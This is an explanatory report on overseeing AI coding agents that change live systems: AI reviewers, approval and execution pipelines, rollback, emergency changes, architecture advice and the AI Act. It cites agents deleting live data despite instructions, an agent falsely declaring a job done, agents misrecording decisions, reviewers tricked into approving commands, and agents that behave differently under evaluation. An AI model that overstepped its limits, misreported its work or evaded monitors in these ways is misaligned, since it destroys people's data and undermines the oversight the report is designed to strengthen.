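AI reviewers can also be accurate. In OpenAI's tests, a separate agent reviewed actions that a coding agent wanted to take outside its restricted workspace. According to Trębacz and colleagues, it approved 99.1% of real requests and stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far, for instance by deleting data or weakening security. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the AI reviewer denied seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

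Anthropic found a similar advantage for software checks in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where software checked the actions. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own settings, so some of the difference may come from who uses each mode.

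Neither company treats its checker as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to trick the reviewing agent into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewing agent may not detect an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

#### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of harmful changes would together miss 16% if their errors were independent, but still 40% if they always missed the same ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer misses nearly the same faults as the AI that wrote the code when both are from the same family, unless the reviewer has an outside statement of what the code should do.

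The evidence supports part of this argument. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. OpenAI's code reviewer found a larger share of bugs in human-written code than in code written by its own underlying model, although Trębacz and colleagues could test it only on bugs people had already identified.

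Using a different model for review seems to help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. Two reviews by the model that produced the work found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from using a different model.

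Whether a human review is worthwhile for the firm depends on what share of the harmful changes that passed the first check the person catches. If an AI reviewer stops 60% of harmful medium changes and a person catches 60% of the remainder, each human review saves about €96, more than its €40 cost. If the person mostly misses the same faults as the AI and catches only 20% of the remainder, each review saves €32, less than it costs.

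Giving the second reviewer different information may help more than choosing a different model. A reviewer who sees only the agent's logs is unlikely to find the yearly tax report, but one with a list of every report that reads the database might find it. An AI reviewer can check that list as well as a person can if the company keeps one, but if only someone in the finance department knows about the report, a person has to ask them.

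AI can take over the review of most minor changes and some medium ones, and screen the rest for a human reviewer. For major changes, even a very good AI check leaves a large expected loss, so the firm should require human approval as well.

### Should a good record earn an agent more freedom?

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus supports relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing autonomy in stages and withdrawing it after failures. Relaxing approval for a reliable agent also frees reviewers to examine riskier changes.

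Meta keeps a separate record for each set of instructions it gives its code-editing agent, such as those for removing unused code. To qualify for release without human review, a set must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and have few reversals and few human rejections. It must also have produced enough changes for its record to be meaningful. Meta caps how many changes each set can release per day, and permanently blocks some sets that have caused incidents or affect sensitive areas.

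Telukunta and colleagues propose an error budget, an allowance for bad decisions over a given period. The agent gets more autonomy while it stays within the budget and loses some as it uses the budget up. This makes the rule for withdrawing autonomy clear in advance, when nobody is under pressure to make an exception.

The main objection is that records provide little evidence about rare harm. If an agent makes $n$ changes and none is harmful, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the example, human review of a medium change is no longer worthwhile when the chance of harm falls below about 0.33%. Showing that the chance is that low takes around 900 medium changes with no harmful ones, or 18 weeks. The agent in the example would almost certainly fail to achieve this, since about 18 of its 900 changes would be harmful.

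Releasing major changes without approval would require the chance of harm to be below about 0.007%. Showing that would take 45,000 clean changes, or more than 86 years at ten a week, so no realistic record can justify skipping approval.

An agent's trial record can also make it look safer than it is. Reviewers may have stopped its worst proposals before they caused incidents, so the firm must count harmful proposals as well as incidents. Some faults, such as one affecting the yearly tax report, appear only after the trial ends. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

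A new model can also make an agent's track record irrelevant. AWS puts a change of model and an increase in autonomy in its highest risk tier, which requires approval from a technical lead and a business owner. After either change, the firm should test the agent again before restoring its previous level of autonomy.

These objections are strong against trusting an agent in general, but weaker against a narrow permission for an action that could cause only a small loss. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it easy to revoke. After 18 clean weeks, the payments firm could reasonably let its agent build indexes on certain tables at night, while a person checks a random sample to see whether the agent is still reliable. The agent would still need approval to drop a column, no matter how many indexes it had built.

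## How does an approval step work, from proposal to rollback?

In an approval step, the agent that proposes a change doesn't have the access needed to make it. At the payments firm, the agent submits an exact change and the system gathers evidence about it. A reviewer then decides whether to accept the change, and an executor carries out only what the reviewer accepted.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What can break |
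|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | What the agent found using read-only access | Exact commands for a named database | The request points to a script that someone can edit later |
| Evidence | The commands and the current state of the database | Differences, dependencies, test results and a rollback plan | The search misses a program that uses the column |
| Decision | The evidence and the agent's reasons | An acceptance, an amended version or a rejection | The reviewer lacks authority, or nobody answers |
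| Execution | An approval and the version it covers | A change to the live database | The database has changed since the review, or the connection fails partway |
| Check and record | The live database after the change | A confirmed result or a rollback | Staff trust the agent's report instead of looking |

### Why the agent should lack access

If the agent's database account can only read, the command to drop the column fails even if the agent runs it without approval. Telling the agent to ask before changing anything is less reliable, because it can misread the instruction, lose track of it in a long session, or follow a hostile one planted in a log. Users at Replit and PocketOS relied on instructions to ask first, and the agents deleted live data anyway.

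Jarmak's August 2026 study of coding agents recommends read-only access by default, with write access granted briefly for one action on one target. The firm also has to look for indirect routes to write access, because an agent with a read-only account can still change the database if it can find an administrator's password or get a less restricted program to make the change.

Engineers should test that these limits allow approved actions and block others. The agent's account must not be able to drop the column, and the executor's temporary access must allow building the approved index but not deleting the table. The results apply only to the configuration tested, so engineers need to repeat the tests when roles or tools change.

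Too little read access causes problems as well. Jarmak cites a report on a year of internal deployments in which agents that could see only part of the system reasoned from incomplete information. But an agent can leak anything it can read. The payments agent needs query times and the table structure, but not customers' phone numbers.

### An exact proposal

The proposal should contain the commands themselves, not a description such as "tidy up the customer table":

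```sql
CREATE INDEX customers_phone ON customers (phone);
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN old_ref;
```

The proposal should also name the database and record its state when the agent examined it. If the change runs a script, the proposal has to include the script's full text. Otherwise someone could edit the file after the review, and the approval would cover code that nobody had read.

The system then computes a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash), which is a short code derived from the whole proposal. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint, so the executor can later confirm that it is about to run exactly what the reviewer accepted.

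### Splitting the request in two

The agent put two unrelated commands in one request. One speeds up searches by phone number, and the other deletes a column that holds an old reference. A reviewer who can only accept or reject the whole request must either give up the faster search or risk losing the column.

Once the firm splits the request, it can make the index change at a quiet hour and hold the column change until the finance department answers. The reviewer no longer has a reason to hurry the riskier decision, and each change gets its own tests and rollback plan.

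Some changes belong together. If a new version of a program expects a column to have a new name, renaming the column without installing that version breaks the search page. The system should link such changes, set their order and show the reviewer the whole plan.

### Gathering the evidence

The agent's summary says that the column is unused. The system should collect evidence independently, because the summary may repeat the agent's mistake. It can do most of this automatically:

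- It compares the database before and after the change on a copy, and counts the values that would disappear.
- It searches program code, scheduled jobs and saved reports for the column's name.
- It runs the tests, including jobs that run only once a year.
- It rehearses the rollback and times it.

The search for dependencies is the weakest part. A program can use the column without naming it by requesting every column in the table, and a spreadsheet on someone's laptop may connect directly to the database. The system should therefore list the places it did not search, so that the reviewer knows whom to ask.

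A test failure may also come from the test itself. Jarmak cites a study of 1,960 open-source Java projects in which developers reran 3.2% of automated builds, and about two-thirds of those gave inconsistent results. When a test fails, the system should show which one and why, instead of just a red mark that reviewers learn to ignore.

Producing evidence automatically also makes reviewers more likely to check a change. Jarmak describes five experiments in which people examined AI answers more closely when checking took less effort or mistakes had worse consequences. A reviewer who needs an hour to set up a copy of the database will often skip the test.

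### What the reviewer's screen should show

For the column, the screen might show the following, with invented figures:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Command and target | Drop `old_ref` from `customers` in the live payments database |
| Effect | Deletes values for 1.8 million customers |
| Known uses | No queries in 90 days of logs, but the yearly tax report names the column |
| Not searched | Spreadsheets that connect directly to the database |
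| Test on a copy | Search speed unchanged; tax report fails |
| Rollback | Restore the values from last night's backup; took three hours in rehearsal |
| Requester | The agent, working for an engineer on the support tools team |
| Approval valid | Until 18:00 today, if the table and its known uses have not changed |
| Choices | Accept, amend or reject |

With this information visible, the reviewer can reject the request in a minute. The full logs and test output should be one click away, because a short summary can leave out a fact the reviewer needs.

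The reviewer should see the evidence before the agent's argument. For major changes, the system could hide the argument until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 participants in which measures that forced people to think before accepting an AI's answer reduced over-reliance, although explanations had not. Participants liked the most effective measures least, so the firm should save them for decisions such as approving major changes.

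Jarmak also suggests replacing "Have you reviewed this?" with a question that requires evidence. For the column, the system could ask which program last read it and when. A reviewer can still answer carelessly, but a wrong answer is easier to spot than a box ticked without a review.

If the reviewer amends the change, the system has to treat the amended version as a new proposal, with a new fingerprint and new tests. Someone else should then approve it, because a reviewer who approves a change they partly wrote breaks separation of duties.

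### What an approval covers

An approval should apply to one version of a change, identified by its fingerprint, under stated conditions and for a limited time. The conditions matter because the same command can do different things on different days.

Suppose the finance department stops using the column in its tax report, and a reviewer approves the deletion one morning. That afternoon, another team starts storing loyalty card numbers in the column. The approved command would now destroy data the firm needs. Just before deleting the column, the executor should therefore check that it has no new uses and that a recent backup exists. If either check fails, the request goes back to the reviewer with the new evidence.

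The firm has to list the facts the decision depended on, which must stay the same for the approval to remain valid. It cannot include the whole database, because customers change it every second. Listing too many facts will make approvals lapse constantly for no good reason, but the executor will miss changes that matter if the list is too short.

An expiry time limits the damage from changes that nobody thought to list. It also deals with changes in authority, since the person who approved a deletion on Monday may have moved to another job by Thursday. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating company agents, calls the authority someone holds at a particular time "standing". It recommends replaying a request after the authority, policy or state has changed, to see whether the system now refuses it.

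A command can still arrive after the authority of the executor that sent it has expired. Jarmak gives the example of Chubby, a Google service that lets one program at a time control a resource. A program may lose control while its last request is delayed in the network. Chubby numbers each grant of control, so the receiving server can reject a request that carries an old number. The firm's database likewise needs a way to refuse commands from an executor that no longer has authority.

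If nobody answers before the deadline, the request should fail. Otherwise, the busiest reviewers would approve the most changes by default, and an agent could get any change approved by submitting it when no reviewer is working. Requests should also fail when part of the system breaks. If the executor cannot reach the approval records, it must do nothing.

Requiring explicit approval may delay a useful change by a day when a reviewer is ill. The firm can reduce the delay by passing unanswered requests to a second reviewer. It can reasonably treat silence as approval only for changes it has already decided to release with notice.

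### How the executor applies the change

The executor should be an ordinary program that follows fixed rules. If it were another AI agent, someone might persuade it to make an exception. For each request, it does the following:

1. It confirms that the approver had authority, was not the requester, and gave an approval that is unexpired and unused.
2. It recomputes the fingerprint and checks the conditions.
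3. It records that it is about to start.
4. It obtains temporary access for this operation alone.
5. It applies the change in stages, and stops if a measurement crosses a limit set beforehand.
6. It reads the result from the database, records it and gives up its access.

The stages of a rollout depend on the type of change. A company can install a new program on 1% of its servers and watch for errors, but it cannot usefully drop a database column for 1% of customers. The executor can build the index on a copy of the database first, then on the live database at a quiet hour, and cancel the build if payments slow down.

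The first stage of deleting the column is to save a protected copy of its values and rename the column. The firm then waits until after the next tax report. The original approval has expired by then, so the permanent deletion needs a new one, and the reviewer can first check whether anything broke. Even the rename carries some risk, because on many databases it briefly needs exclusive access to the table. If it has to wait for a slow query, other queries queue behind it, so the executor should give up after a few seconds and try later.

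#### When nobody knows whether the change happened

The connection may fail after the database has accepted a command but before the executor has recorded the result. Retrying could repeat the change, but assuming it succeeded could mean it is never made.

In a test, Jarmak killed a program after it had requested a code merge but before it had recorded the outcome. On restart, a simple version requested the merge again and reported success. A more careful version had recorded the planned merge before requesting it. On restart, it found that record without a result, alerted a person and marked the job as failed. This report was accurate, though it looked worse than the simple version's.

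The executor can check the table to see whether the column still exists. A payment is harder to check, so many payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that identifies a request. If the executor sends the same key twice, the service treats the second request as a repeat and does not pay again.

#### Checking and recording the result

The final check should examine the live system, because an agent's report can be wrong even about its own work. Jarmak describes an agent that took over a job with nearly all the items on its task list already ticked off. The agent ticked off the rest and declared the job done, although neither it nor the previous attempt had changed anything.

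The executor should confirm that the index exists and that searches have become faster. The record should include the request, the evidence the reviewer saw, the decision, the version that ran and the result. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act also sets a minimum period for keeping certain logs.

The firm should record refusals as carefully as approvals. Sure points out that logs can prove what happened without proving that the controls would have stopped an invalid action.

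### An approval queue that failed its audit

Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that an agent was not allowed to make. Jarmak later audited the queue by following an action from approval to its lasting effect to see whether a person could really stop it.

Jarmak's queue failed when some scripts kept running without a required component, so the action did not wait for a reviewer. Commands could also run without the validation that the queue was supposed to enforce, which made it less certain that what ran was what a person had reviewed. The system could report an approval even when an action had bypassed the reviewer.

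Another of Jarmak's systems had a similar fault. It required an agent to reproduce a bug before changing any code, but stopped enforcing this when one program was missing from the machine.

These cases come from Jarmak's own systems, so they do not show how common such faults are. Jarmak also found no strong published evidence on whether approval gates work in general, and concludes that each team has to test its own. The cases are still a useful warning, because Jarmak had designed the queue specifically to keep these decisions with a person.

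The payments firm could run the same kind of test on an isolated copy of its systems:

- Reject a request to delete a dummy table, then check that the table still exists.
- Approve a request, change one character, and send it to the executor.
- Use an approval after it has expired, and use another one twice.
- Switch off each part of the approval system in turn, and submit a request each time.
- Try to make the same change through a different tool or account.

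The testers should check the database itself, because the approval screen may show "rejected" even though the table has been deleted. The test copy must be isolated from the live system, where a failed test would be a real incident.

### What rollback cannot recover

If the firm drops the column and later needs the values, restoring the whole database to last night's state would erase every payment made since then. Engineers would instead have to extract the old values from a backup, if it still exists, and match them to current customers. If the firm keeps backups for 35 days and the tax report fails five months later, the values are gone. A backup has to last longer than it might take someone to notice the loss, so the protected copy should be kept until after the tax report. The firm should check that its privacy rules allow keeping it that long.

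Backups also fail if the mistake that damages a system can destroy them too. Jarmak advises against giving an agent any access that lets it delete or replace backups, or shorten how long the company keeps them. The agent may still need to see when the last backup succeeded.

Restoring data does not undo effects outside the database. If a faulty change sends 10,000 customers a demand for money, the firm can correct its records, but the customers have already read the message and some may have paid. The firm can only take compensating actions, such as an apology and a refund. The refund can fail, and even if it succeeds, it does not reverse any overdraft fee that a customer's bank charged in the meantime.

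Rollback is itself a change to a live system, so it needs approval too. The firm should approve the rollback plan together with the original change, so that nobody has to wait for a second review during an outage. The plan goes out of date, however. For example, after a new program has stored data in a new format for a week, the old version may be unable to read it.

### Emergency changes

During an outage, the normal sequence may take too long. The safest way to save time is to approve a few narrow actions in advance. The payments firm might let its agent restart the search service up to three times an hour, or roll it back to the last approved version. Jarmak lets an agent restart services without asking but requires fresh confirmation for every deletion.

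An advance approval should specify the action, the system and the limits as precisely as an ordinary approval does. An approval to "do whatever is necessary to restore service" would let an agent delete and recreate a live environment, as Kiro reportedly did.

#### Stopping safely

Staff also need a control that stops the agent and the executor. Stopping a program partway through a change can make things worse, for example by leaving servers on different versions, so the firm should decide in advance what a safe state is for each type of change. For the index, reaching that state means cancelling the build and removing any unfinished index. For the column, the executor should stop between stages, while the values still exist.

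The stop control should withdraw the executor's access and prevent new work from starting, and the agent must not be able to override it. Staff should be able to stop one action without freezing everything, or they may hesitate to use the control. Stopping the executor cannot restore a column the database has already deleted or recall a message already sent.

#### Bypassing the usual review

Some emergencies will not match any action approved in advance. Jarmak argues that an approval step with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay is the greater danger, but that unrecorded exceptions make the step optional whenever people feel pressure. The record should include who made the exception and why, what it allowed, what they knew when they decided, and what still needs to be done.

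A reviewer who was not involved in an emergency change should examine it soon afterwards, ideally the next working day. They should confirm that the change worked, remove temporary access and decide whether to keep or replace it. They should also check whether there really was an emergency, because teams may use the faster route to avoid ordinary review.

### The PHP fixes of October 2026

Waiting for review can also be dangerous. On 21 October 2026, the foundation that maintains PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

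Researchers found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a security team used AI to help develop working attacks, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. The PHP Foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone else.

Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, on 17 October. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reported that someone published a working attack online that week, and that security agencies told organisations to patch immediately or take their systems offline. Some websites went offline temporarily, according to Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026).

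Suppose the payments firm had an affected server and, to use invented figures, each day without the fix carried a 0.5% chance of a €4 million loss, or €20,000 a day on average. Waiting two days for a change advisory board would cost an average of €40,000. If the fix had a 1.5% chance of breaking something, the rate for emergency changes in the FCA's sample, and the damage would be €50,000, even a perfect review would save an average of only €750.

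A 20-minute check could still be worthwhile. The delay would add about €280 of risk, and the reviewer's time would cost perhaps €50. If the check caught 60% of faulty fixes, it would save €450. With these figures, the firm should shorten the review to 20 minutes instead of skipping it.

Approval was one source of delay among several. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An up-to-date list of systems would have saved some of that time without weakening review. An agent with read-only access could keep that list and prepare the fix for a person to approve.

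Reports differ on how widespread the attacks were. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported "mass activity" soon after the release, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found confirmed attacks but no mass ones. Both could be right if much of the activity was failed attempts. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted.

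The lack of a disaster does not show that waiting would have been safe. The largest hosts had installed the fixes early, and Whittaker notes that the flaws were hard to exploit. Companies had to decide on 21 October, before anyone knew how the attacks would develop. Urgency still depends on the flaw. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported another PHP flaw days later that did not get an emergency fix.

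Lojo (2026), in *After Black October*, advised teams that had installed the fixes to verify them, check their configurations and investigate earlier attack attempts. The investigation matters because a fix closes the hole but does not remove an attacker who got in before the firm installed it.

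## How should people review AI advice on system architecture?

Approval steps hold commands until a person approves them, so they often miss architecture advice, which often contains no commands. When an engineer accepts an agent's recommendation to reorganise a system, the live system doesn't change that day, so no test fails and there is nothing to roll back. The effects come months later, through dozens of changes that may each look sensible.

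A company may take years to find out that an AI's architecture recommendation was bad, and by then other systems may rely on it. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that architecture decisions become costly to revise as a system grows. The delay also makes it hard to measure what share of bad recommendations reviewers catch. Reviewers have to judge the assumptions behind a recommendation before anyone knows the outcome.

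In July 2026, 22 practitioners and researchers discussing AI and architecture at a conference agreed that oversight should depend on how uncertain a decision is and how much it would cost to change (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026, *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*). They were volunteers from one expert community, but their rule is sensible. For example, a team can accept an agent's choice of charting tool with little review because it can replace a poor one in a day.

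### Review boards and decision records

Many large companies send major designs to an architecture review board, typically made up of senior engineers and people from security, operations and the business. A team presents a problem and the design it prefers. The board asks how the design fits with other systems, what it will cost and what happens when a part fails. It decides whether to pursue the design at all, unlike a change advisory board, which considers changes that are nearly ready to deploy. In many companies, developers without the title of architect make architectural decisions as they work.

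There is little public evidence on whether architecture review boards improve decisions.

Teams write down the result in an architecture decision record, a short document that they often keep with the code. It usually has four parts:

- **Context:** the problem, the requirements and the known limits
- **Options:** the designs the team considered, including leaving things as they are
- **Choice:** the option the team selected, and why
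- **Consequences:** what becomes easier, harder or more expensive

A written record of an architecture decision lets a new engineer check, two years later, whether the facts behind the decision still hold. Many teams never write one, partly because it takes effort, so writing it is an obvious task to give to an AI agent.

Some companies also use formal evaluation methods. In the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), people from across the business rank the qualities they need, such as speed and security, and look for design choices that improve one but weaken another. An ATAM evaluation typically takes three to four person-weeks, so many companies skip it.

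### What studies of AI advice have found

Early research tested whether a model's decision resembled the one a team had made. Dhar, Vaidhyanathan and Varma collected 95 decision records from five public sources for *Can LLMs Generate Architectural Design Decisions?* (2024). They gave language models the context from each record and compared the models' decisions with the recorded ones. GPT-4 wrote relevant decisions but fell short of human level. It scored 0.849 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

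That score is a weak measure of the quality of advice. T5-small, a far smaller model, scored 0.835, although the researchers found its decisions poor when they read them. A model could also score badly by recommending something better than what the team chose. *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025) used a much larger set of 4,344 records but still measured similarity to existing text.

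In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) had five models write arguments for 100 decisions from Stack Overflow and GitHub, two sites where developers discuss their work. The models produced 63% to 72% of the arguments that human experts had given, and most of their additional arguments were helpful too. Only about 2% to 3% of arguments were potentially misleading, but a reviewer has to find each of these among 30 or more that sound equally reasonable.

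Two reviews from 2025 found weak testing in research on AI for software architecture. *Generative AI for Software Architecture* (Esposito, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 46 academic and industry works, 43 of which reported no architecture analysis method for checking the AI's output. Schmid and colleagues reviewed 18 articles and, according to Wang and colleagues, found that evaluations were often small and many had no baseline.

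A newer study, *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan, 2026), comes closer to what a review board does. In it, AI agents playing a customer, a manager, an architect and an evaluation team formally evaluated 39 published designs, 18 of them using ATAM. Each evaluation took two to seven minutes on average and cost about $0.40 with the most expensive model.

Two of the researchers compared the results with the original human evaluations. Depending on the model and method, they gave the agents 3.9 to 4.5 out of 5 for relevance and 3.2 to 3.9 for completeness. One agent raised a concern about how long realistic missile simulations would take in a wargame system, which the human evaluation had not included. But the agents often listed trivial risks beside critical ones, and they had no information about the companies' budgets or their teams' abilities. The agents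 also worked from tidy summaries of published cases, so they would probably do worse with a company's incomplete and contradictory documents.

Newer models have overtaken the ones in these experiments, so the error rates are out of date. Even an excellent model cannot work out a company's budgets and teams from a diagram, but the company could provide this information if the model requests it. None of these studies followed a system for years to find out whether the AI's advice had been good.

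### Should the firm split its billing system?

The payments firm charges merchants through a billing system made up of one program and one database. The system calculates fees, issues invoices, collects payments and keeps the ledger, the official record of money owed and paid. At the end of each month, issuing the invoices takes five hours and slows everything else down.

Suppose an agent recommends splitting the system into four services, each with its own database, so that the firm can give invoicing more servers. It supplies a clear diagram and estimates that the split will save €30,000 a year. In a real case, reviewers would need to check the kinds of assumption behind this recommendation.

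| Topic | What the agent assumes | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Invoicing is slow because it lacks computing power | Where the five hours go |
| Cost | The split will pay for itself | The cost of building and running four services |
| Team skills | The team can run four services | Who would repair a failure at 3 a.m., and whether they have done it before |
| Data consistency | Invoices and the ledger will still agree | Every operation that now updates both |
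| Legal limits | The firm may divide and move the records freely | Rules on invoice numbers, retention and where data may be stored |

Measuring the load might answer the question. If the program spends four of the five hours waiting for the ledger, even unlimited servers for invoicing would save only one hour.

The saving could also be too small. Suppose six engineers need six months for the split, at €9,000 per person per month. The work would cost €324,000, which would take almost 11 years to recover even if running four services cost nothing extra.

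Data consistency is the least visible problem. With one database, the program can save an invoice and its ledger entry together, so that either both exist or neither does. After the split, the invoice service may save an invoice just before its connection to the ledger service fails. The merchant then receives a bill that is missing from the firm's accounts. Engineers can handle this, but they have to build automatic retries and regular comparisons of the two databases. The finance department also has to say how long the two may differ.

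The reviewer probably needs help with the legal requirements. In the EU, for example, a VAT invoice needs a sequential number that identifies it uniquely, so two copies of the invoice service must never issue the same number. Finance and legal staff should confirm which rules apply.

The reviewer should compare the proposed services with the code. *Structural Validation of LLM-Generated Microservice Decompositions Using Source-Code Dependencies* (2026) warns that a plausible split can separate parts that depend heavily on each other. *MicroAgent* (2026) reports that, in tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, one proposed service contained three pieces of code that did not exist. In another case, a model appeared to group code by similar names instead of by how the program used it. A tool that lists the connections in the code can reveal both kinds of mistake.

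Finally, the reviewer should ask what else would solve the problem. *Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures* (2026) recommends starting with a single program that has clear internal boundaries and moving parts out gradually. It makes an exception for systems that will certainly be very large and have highly variable traffic. The billing system is busy for one night a month, so the firm could first try spreading the invoices over several nights.

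### Stating requirements before seeing the advice

A reviewer who starts with the agent's diagram may spend the whole meeting discussing where to divide the system and never ask whether to divide it. One focus group participant described this as being blind to part of the "solution space". The reviewer may then approve a design that works without discovering better ones.

Some companies may be moving towards showing reviewers the AI's advice first. In the CNCF forecast, agents give architects a risk score and a go/no-go recommendation before the architects review a deployment. That would save preparation time, but reviewers would see the conclusion before they had thought about the problem.

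Experiments in other fields suggest that it matters whether reviewers form their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's advice. In one study from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake declined to give a judgment 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. For an architecture decision, "we don't know yet" is often the right answer, because it leads to a measurement or a trial.

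Bad advice can still sway people who have already formed their own view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists assessed a case, saw an AI system's advice and then assessed the case again. On average, they moved about halfway towards the advice, and they moved further under time pressure.

People also tend to give advice too little weight compared with their own first opinion, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), whose participants did this with AI recommendations. Neither experiment involved software architects, so the best review procedure for them is uncertain.

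A reasonable approach is to have reviewers commit to requirements, and not to a favourite design:

1. The engineer who received the agent's proposal describes only the problem to the reviewers, for example that invoicing takes five hours and slows payments.
2. The people affected state what they need in numbers. Finance might require invoices within three hours and a ledger that is never more than a minute behind.
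3. Each reviewer separately writes down two or three options, including doing nothing, and what evidence would favour each one.
4. Everyone reads the agent's advice and compares it with the requirements.
5. The reviewers note what the advice changed in their thinking, and why.

If the agent has found an option that nobody listed, reviewers can judge it fairly against the requirements. The procedure might take half a day, so the firm should save it for decisions that are uncertain and hard to reverse.

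### A small trial

A trial should test the assumption most likely to make the plan fail. The connection between invoicing and the ledger is a much better thing to test than the code that turns invoices into PDF files. Engineers could easily move that code into a separate service, but doing so would reveal almost nothing about load or consistency.

The firm could build a rough version of the invoice service and run it on an isolated copy of last month's data, without sending anything to merchants. Before starting, the reviewers would write down what counts as failure:

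- The run takes more than three hours.
- Any invoice total differs from the original.
- After engineers cut the connection to the ledger partway through and restore it, any invoice has no ledger entry or has two.

Two engineers could do this in three weeks for about €12,500. If the trial had a 60% chance of exposing a mistaken split and saving the €324,000, it would be worth running whenever the split had more than about a 6% chance of being a mistake.

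A three-week trial is too short to show whether the team can run four services for years. The engineers who would be on call should carry it out themselves, because they will at least learn how hard the failures are to diagnose.

### When the agent also writes the decision record

If one agent writes both the proposal and the record, the record may simply repeat the case for the proposal. Options that the agent never considered will be missing, and later readers may assume that people examined and rejected them.

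Agents can also misreport what people decided. In *GADR* (2026), an agent wrote 17 decision records from five meeting transcripts. They covered about 18 of the 23 decisions that senior developers identified. But the agent sometimes recorded a tentative discussion as an accepted decision. In the billing case, "we could split this up" might become "the team decided to split the system".

Invented reasons are harder to notice. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested wrote many helpful arguments that the experts had not given. These arguments are useful before a decision, but the record of a decision should contain only the reasons people had for it. If the firm split its billing system to speed up invoicing and the record also lists security as a reason, a future engineer may keep the split for a benefit that nobody wanted or checked.

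Mistakes in decision records can also affect coding agents' later work. Focus group participants said these records now serve as a memory for agents, which otherwise forget earlier sessions. In a small test in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), written architecture guidance raised the quality score of an agent's work from 5.08 to 8.42. An agent that follows good guidance this closely would probably follow a mistaken record too.

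The agent can still collect measurements and draft the context and options. A named person should write the choice and the reasons in their own words, mark untested assumptions, and state which parts the agent wrote. One participant said that people should never be able to say "the AI did it". Another described a document of architecture rules that agents must follow but only humans may edit.

The focus group doubted that one person could be accountable for a huge system run by AI. Participants thought the alternatives were for the AI vendor to pay for damage or for the company to employ enough people to oversee the system properly. For the billing split, the head of billing could be accountable for the decision, while finance and operations each sign off on the assumptions they can check.

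### Approving the direction and the later changes

Accepting the recommendation should allow the firm to plan the split but not to carry it out. Otherwise an agent could treat one meeting as permission for hundreds of operational changes, including deleting the old billing tables. Each change still needs the approval its own risk requires.

| Decision | What it allows | What should stop the work |
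|---|---|---|
| Approve the direction | Planning and an isolated trial | The trial fails one of its tests |
| Build the first service | A new invoice service that runs beside the old program | Invoices from the two versions differ |
| Switch over | Live invoices from the new service | Errors or delays pass an agreed limit |
| Remove the old part | Deletion of the old code and tables | The new service has not yet completed two month-ends without trouble |

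The reviewer of a single change should not have to debate the split again, but needs a way to report that one of the assumptions behind the split has failed. The board should also agree at the start that the firm may stop after the first service, because the other three may not be worth building if the first solves the invoicing problem.

Small changes can also contain architecture decisions that nobody has submitted for review. In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent build a customer service chatbot from three different prompts. The simplest version had 141 lines of code in two files. For the largest version, the prompt listed tools that the chatbot could use, and the agent wrote 827 lines in six files and added a database. More capable software needs more code, and the researchers offer this only as an illustration, but it shows how a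 request for a feature can also determine a system's structure.

People may not notice that they have let AI make an architecture decision. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students repeatedly denied letting AI make these decisions. Yet some had used it to generate the basic structure of their project's backend, which settled many of those decisions.

Automated checks can catch some of these cases. Tools such as ArchUnit test whether code follows structural rules, for instance that only the invoice service may use the invoice database. Konrad and colleagues suggest flagging any new dependency on a database for review. At the payments firm, such a rule would flag an agent's attempt to speed up a search by creating a second copy of the customer data.

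## When do the AI Act's oversight rules cover an agent that changes systems?

The AI Act's human oversight rules apply only to high-risk AI systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to do, not on how much damage it could cause. The rules therefore do not cover the payments firm's agent, even though it can delete data about every customer. For high-risk agents, the rules do not start until December 2027.

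### Is the agent a high-risk AI system?

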